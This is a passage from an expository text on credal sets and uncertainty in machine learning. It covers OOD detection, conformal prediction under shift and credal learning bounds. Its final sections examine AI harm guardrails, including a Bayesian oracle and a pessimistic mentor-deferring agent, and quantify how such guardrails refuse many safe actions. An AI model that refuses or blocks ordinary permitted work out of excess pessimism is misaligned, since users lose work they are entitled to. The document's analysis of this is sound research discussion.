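Total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty on the synthetic table, contrary to what the theory suggests. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. They also point out that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the use of it.

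### Is OOD detection a good test?

Researchers often treat OOD detection as evidence about epistemic uncertainty in general. In their paper on decalibration, Hofman and colleagues describe strong detection as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, goes further, calling model uncertainty the "premier method" for detecting OOD inputs because it measures the model's knowledge about a specific prediction.

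Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs confuses two questions. The uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, whereas out-of-distribution detection is about whether the input came from a different source than the training data. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous photograph, and a network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

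Adding more networks doesn't necessarily improve novelty detection, because all of them may learn the same features. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help either. Training on more cars and trucks should reduce epistemic uncertainty about the labels, but a dog would still belong to neither class.

Measuring how unusual an input's features are has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A standard feature-distance method had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. In the *probly* benchmark, the network that checks for typical features reached 0.899 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but only 0.681 for ImageNet, where the ordinary single network reached 0.777.

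Results for temperature scaling give a reason to doubt that AUROC measures epistemic uncertainty. The method rescales a trained network's scores by one constant and adds no information about which other models are plausible. Yet its AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet was 0.788, slightly above the deep ensemble's 0.783.

Credal coverage is a more direct test, and the results are much less flattering. Besides CIFAR-10H, Hofman and colleagues reported coverage and efficiency on three other collections of first-order data:

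| | Mouse bone, coverage | Mouse bone, efficiency | QualityMRI, coverage | QualityMRI, efficiency | Synthetic shapes, coverage | Synthetic shapes, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.029 | 0.862 | 0.233 | 0.874 | 0.296 | 0.880 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.036 | 0.877 | 0.267 | 0.870 | 0.305 | 0.880 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.045 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.331 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

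These figures use the class intervals for all three methods. On the microscope images of mouse bone, the intervals contained the vote distribution less than 5% of the time. Each image had about 15 votes, so chance explains some of the misses, but probably not most. The one high coverage figure, on QualityMRI, came with intervals that were 0.67 wide on average. The same methods were among the best at OOD detection, so good detection did not mean high coverage here or in the 2025 comparison.

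Despite the critique, someone who wants to detect house numbers among CIFAR-10 images can still use the AUROC results to choose a detector. The results are weak evidence only for the broader claim that a method's uncertainty estimates reflect the limits of what it has learned. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* sensibly acknowledges the critique, still reports OOD detection, and adds tests of coverage and efficiency.

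### Answers with more than one class

AUARC and AUROC use only one number per input, so they don't reflect that a credal classifier can return several classes. Suppose a system withholds its diagnosis for two scans with the same uncertainty score. The credal set might leave two diagnoses open for the first scan and six for the second. The first is much more useful to a doctor, but both count the same in the accuracy-rejection curve.

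A fair test would have to let the ordinary ensemble return a set of classes too, since a single distribution can also produce one. It could take one ensemble's predictions, choose one set of classes by E-admissibility and another from the averaged prediction, and compare how useful the sets are at the same average size. The controlled study always returns the single class with the highest average probability, and the *probly* benchmark leaves a general treatment of decision rules to future work.

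## Distribution shift and worst-case bounds on harm

An uncertainty score can detect that the data have changed even when the model's predictions on the new data are poor. In their work on evidential networks, Caprio and colleagues trained two credal models, one evidential and one Bayesian, on clean images of handwritten digits and added random noise to the test images. The evidential model distinguished noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.934, but classified only 48% of the noisy images correctly. The Bayesian model had a lower AUROC, 0.788, but classified 90% of the noisy images correctly.

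Detection is enough if a person checks every flagged input. A system that keeps acting on its probability bounds also needs those bounds to hold on the new data, and AUROC doesn't measure whether they do.

### Agreement at the wrong hospital

Suppose a hospital puts a metal marker on the X-rays of patients it considers urgent. Half of its X-rays have the marker. Of these, 95% show pneumonia, compared with 5% of the others. Three networks trained on the hospital's X-rays all learn to rely on the marker, and they estimate the probability of pneumonia in a marked X-ray as 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96.

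At a second hospital, every X-ray has the marker, but only 10% of the patients have pneumonia. The networks' interval for the probability of pneumonia is still [0.94, 0.96]. More X-rays from the first hospital would only narrow the interval around 0.95. The interval's width cannot be used to detect the error, because a marked X-ray from the second hospital can look exactly like one from the first.

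*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in a single network. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the relationship between a digit's colour and its group varied between data sources. After ordinary training, the network classified 96.1% of digits correctly where red always meant a low digit, but only 28.3% where red always meant a high digit.

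Caprio and colleagues give a formula for how much a wrong credal set can matter. If a set of labels has a probability of at least 1 − γ under every distribution in the credal set, and the true distribution is within total variation distance δ of the credal set, then the labels' true probability is at least

1 − γ − δ

At the second hospital, the true distribution is 0.84 away from the networks' credal set. The set gives the label "pneumonia" a lower probability of 0.94, so the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.94 − 0.84 = 0.10. This bound equals the true rate, but calculating it requires already knowing that rate.

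### What shift does to conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable. If the distribution of inputs and labels shifts by a total variation distance of 0.2, coverage of the true label can fall from 90% to 70%.

One way to guard against the worst case is to calibrate more strictly. To keep 90% coverage under every shift of up to 0.05, one can calibrate for 95%. This quickly becomes useless, because allowing for a shift of 0.1 would require calibrating for 100%, which means returning every label.

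Reweighting usually gives smaller sets when the developer knows how the inputs have changed. Each calibration example gets a weight w, which is how many times more common its kind of input is in the new data than in the calibration data. A candidate label's p-value is then

(w of the new input + total w of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (w of the new input + total w of all calibration examples)

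In the earlier example with nine calibration photographs, "fox" had a p-value of 0.1 and was just outside the 90% region. Suppose the three photographs with the highest scores were taken at night, and night photographs make up one third of the calibration population but two thirds of the new one. Night photographs then have a weight of 2 and day photographs a weight of 0.5. For a new night photograph with the same class probabilities, the p-value of "fox" is 2/(2 + 6 + 3) = 0.18, so the region now includes it.

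This restores the guarantee only if the weights are accurate and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. It can't help at the second hospital, because 95% of the marked X-rays in the calibration data show pneumonia whatever weight they get. It also fails for kinds of input missing from the calibration data.

With an interval width calibrated on clean digits, Caprio and colleagues' single evidential network could underestimate the larger reference model's worst-case expected loss by 0.023 on average on clean test images, but by 0.347 on noisy ones. They propose calibrating a separate width on examples of each expected corruption and using the largest. Widening the interval can only reduce the underestimation, so the guarantee then holds for every expected corruption, but not for others. The wider interval also produces larger label sets.

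### A credal set of data sources

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses a credal set to model distribution shift from the start. Each member of the set is a possible source of data, given as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, rather than a prediction for one input. A developer with training sets from several hospitals can estimate a distribution for each, mix each estimate with a small share of any other distribution, and take the convex hull of the results.

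Suppose a developer chooses the model with the fewest errors on n examples from one source in the set. With probability at least 1 − c, its error rate on any other source in the set is at most

best error rate on the first source + √(2 × (log |H| + log(2/c)) / n) + η

Here |H| is the number of candidate models, and η is the diameter of the credal set, the largest total variation distance between two of its members. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and c = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.046. This term comes from a classical result that holds for any distribution. Caprio and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses the corners of the credal set, and one for infinitely many candidate models.

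The diameter η is the only term in the bound that accounts for shift. It is enough because a model's error rates under two distributions can't differ by more than the distance between them. For the two hospitals, this distance is 0.875. A model that follows the marker has an error rate of 5% at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The bound for the second hospital is 0.05 + 0.046 + 0.875, or about 97%, which is correct but rules out almost nothing.

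The bound is more useful when the sources are similar. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) gives the exact diameter when only the labels are uncertain. If two hospitals have the same kinds of X-rays and their doctors would label at most 3% of them differently, η is at most 0.03.

All of this assumes that the new source is in the credal set. Caprio and colleagues consider this natural when the tasks are similar, and leave guaranteeing it to future work. One of their examples shows how easily the assumption can fail. The first training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. To avoid lower probabilities of zero, their method uses each number's smallest *positive* frequency as its lower probability. For 4 this is 1/3, so every distribution in the credal set gives 4 a probability of at least 1/3. But the second training set has no 4s, so the credal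 set excludes that training set's observed distribution, even though it was used to build the credal set.

### Leaving the degree of caution to the user

Protecting against the worst source can be wasteful if the user knows the model will run in an ordinary setting. Singh and colleagues therefore train one network that takes as an extra input a number λ between 0 and 1, which the user sets at deployment. For each λ, they train the network to minimise the average loss over the worst 1 − λ share of the training sources, called the conditional value at risk. If four hospitals have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, the conditional value at risk is 8% at λ = 0, 13% at λ = 0.5 and 20% at λ = 1.

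They prove that the network's loss at the user's λ approaches the best achievable value as training uses more examples per source and samples more values of λ. This guarantee covers only mixtures of the training sources, so it doesn't apply to a hospital unlike any of them.

On the coloured digits, the accuracies were:

| Training method | Red means a low digit | Colour is uninformative | Red means a high digit |
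|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Worst case | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| λ chosen by the user | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The last row makes the method look slightly better than it should, because it uses a λ suited to each column, 0 for the first and close to 1 for the others. Being able to choose λ helps only users who know roughly which situation they face. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their risk aversion, and that training for every λ takes more computation. These were small experiments from 2024. More recent work has used a similar objective to train ensembles.

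### Ensembles trained for different shifts

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives each network in an ensemble a different degree of caution. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. Here the set contains every reweighting of the training examples in which no example counts for more than 1/s times its usual weight, so the worst case is the average loss on the share s of examples with the highest losses. Network i of M trains on the share

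s_i = s₁ + (1 − s₁) × (i − 1)/(M − 1)

With five networks and s₁ = 0.5, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. The ensemble's prediction is an interval credal set.

With 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the paper reports these AUROC values for detecting images from CIFAR-100:

| | Mutual information | Entropy difference of the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.906 | 0.916 |
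| Robust training | 0.916 | 0.925 |

The training and the score each add about 0.01. Of the methods tested, this one also ranked its answers best on the shifted hospital images. But the assumed strength of the shift, s₁, hardly mattered. With five networks, the AUROC against house numbers stayed between 0.958 and 0.966 as s₁ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the AUROC on four other collections changed by at most 0.002. The gain may therefore have little to do with anticipating a particular range of shifts.

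An example can also have a high loss because it is mislabelled. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the AUROC against house numbers fell from 0.966 to 0.889, although the credal wrapper did worse, at 0.837.

The paper does not guarantee that the intervals contain the truth on shifted data, and the X-ray example shows why such a guarantee would be difficult. For a network that uses only the marker, the hard examples are the 5% of X-rays on which the marker is misleading. With s = 0.5, their weight can double to 10%, which lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia for a marked X-ray from 0.95 to 0.90. The ensemble's interval is then [0.90, 0.95], wider than before but still far from 0.10. Even with a much smaller s, the interval's lower end would not fall below 0.50, because below that point the ordinary marked X-rays would become the hard ones.

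### Acting on the worst plausible harm

Some proposals for safe AI systems refuse any action whose upper probability of harm exceeds a limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a committee whose members have different theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but it isn't known which. If that member is in the minority, an average of the members' predictions may miss a danger. Since one member is right, the highest probability of harm that any member gives can't be lower than the true one.

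In practice, some theories fit the data better than others. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the "cautious" theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Suppose three theories remain for some action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.909 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

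The average probability of harm is 0.36%, so a system with a limit of 1% would go ahead. The cautious theory, B, puts the probability at 2%, so a guardrail based on it would refuse. If C is true, even 2% is far too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent data and a countable list of theories, the cautious theory's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

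When data are not independent, the bounds hold only with a chosen probability. One simple bound relies on the fact that the posterior of a true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one twentieth of its prior. A guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least one twentieth of its prior and use the highest harm probability among them.

If A, B and C started with equal weights, C has lost more than 99% of its weight and drops out, so the upper probability is 0.02. But if C started at 0.01, it has lost only 90% of its weight, so it stays and the upper probability is 0.9. An unlikely hypothesis that predicts catastrophe therefore stays in the set until the data count against it.

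*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same kind of pessimism to whole policies. Its idealised agent keeps a set of the most probable world models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them, which is gamma-maximin with policies as the options. The agent can also hand control to a mentor, such as a person. Under an assumption about the available models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

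### The price in needless refusals

A guardrail that acts on its most pessimistic theory raises a false alarm whenever any of its theories does. Suppose it has 50 theories, and each wrongly predicts serious harm for 1% of safe actions. The guardrail then refuses about 40% of safe actions if the theories' mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all make the same mistakes. A more varied set of theories is therefore more likely to contain the true one, but also leads the guardrail to refuse more safe actions.

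More data can help an agent rule out bad theories, but refusing an action gives it no evidence about whether the action was safe. A mentor's actions help by providing data that the agent would not risk collecting. Even so, an agent that avoids unprecedented events also avoids harmless and useful novelties, unless the mentor has tried them first. Matching the mentor is a good result in a dangerous job that people already do well, but it is much less attractive when the purpose of using AI is to do something new.

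### When no theory is right

These guarantees require the true theory to be in the set with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues explain that if it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of overall fit to the data. A theory can fit almost everything well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because rare events contribute little to the overall fit.

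Suppose a system that reads the X-rays may prescribe antibiotics only if the probability of treating someone without pneumonia is below 10%. At the second hospital, the three networks' upper probability for this harm is 0.06, so the system prescribes antibiotics, even though 90% of the patients don't have pneumonia. Using the highest of the three estimates doesn't help when all three networks learned the same thing from the same hospital.

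A nearly true theory is good enough only if its error is small compared with the limit on harm. If some theory in the set is within δ of the truth, the true probability of harm is at most the upper probability plus δ. A δ of 0.02 lowers an ordinary image classifier's 95% guarantee to 93%, which may well be acceptable. But if the limit on the probability of harm is 1%, the same δ would rule out every action, even when every theory in the set gives harm zero probability.
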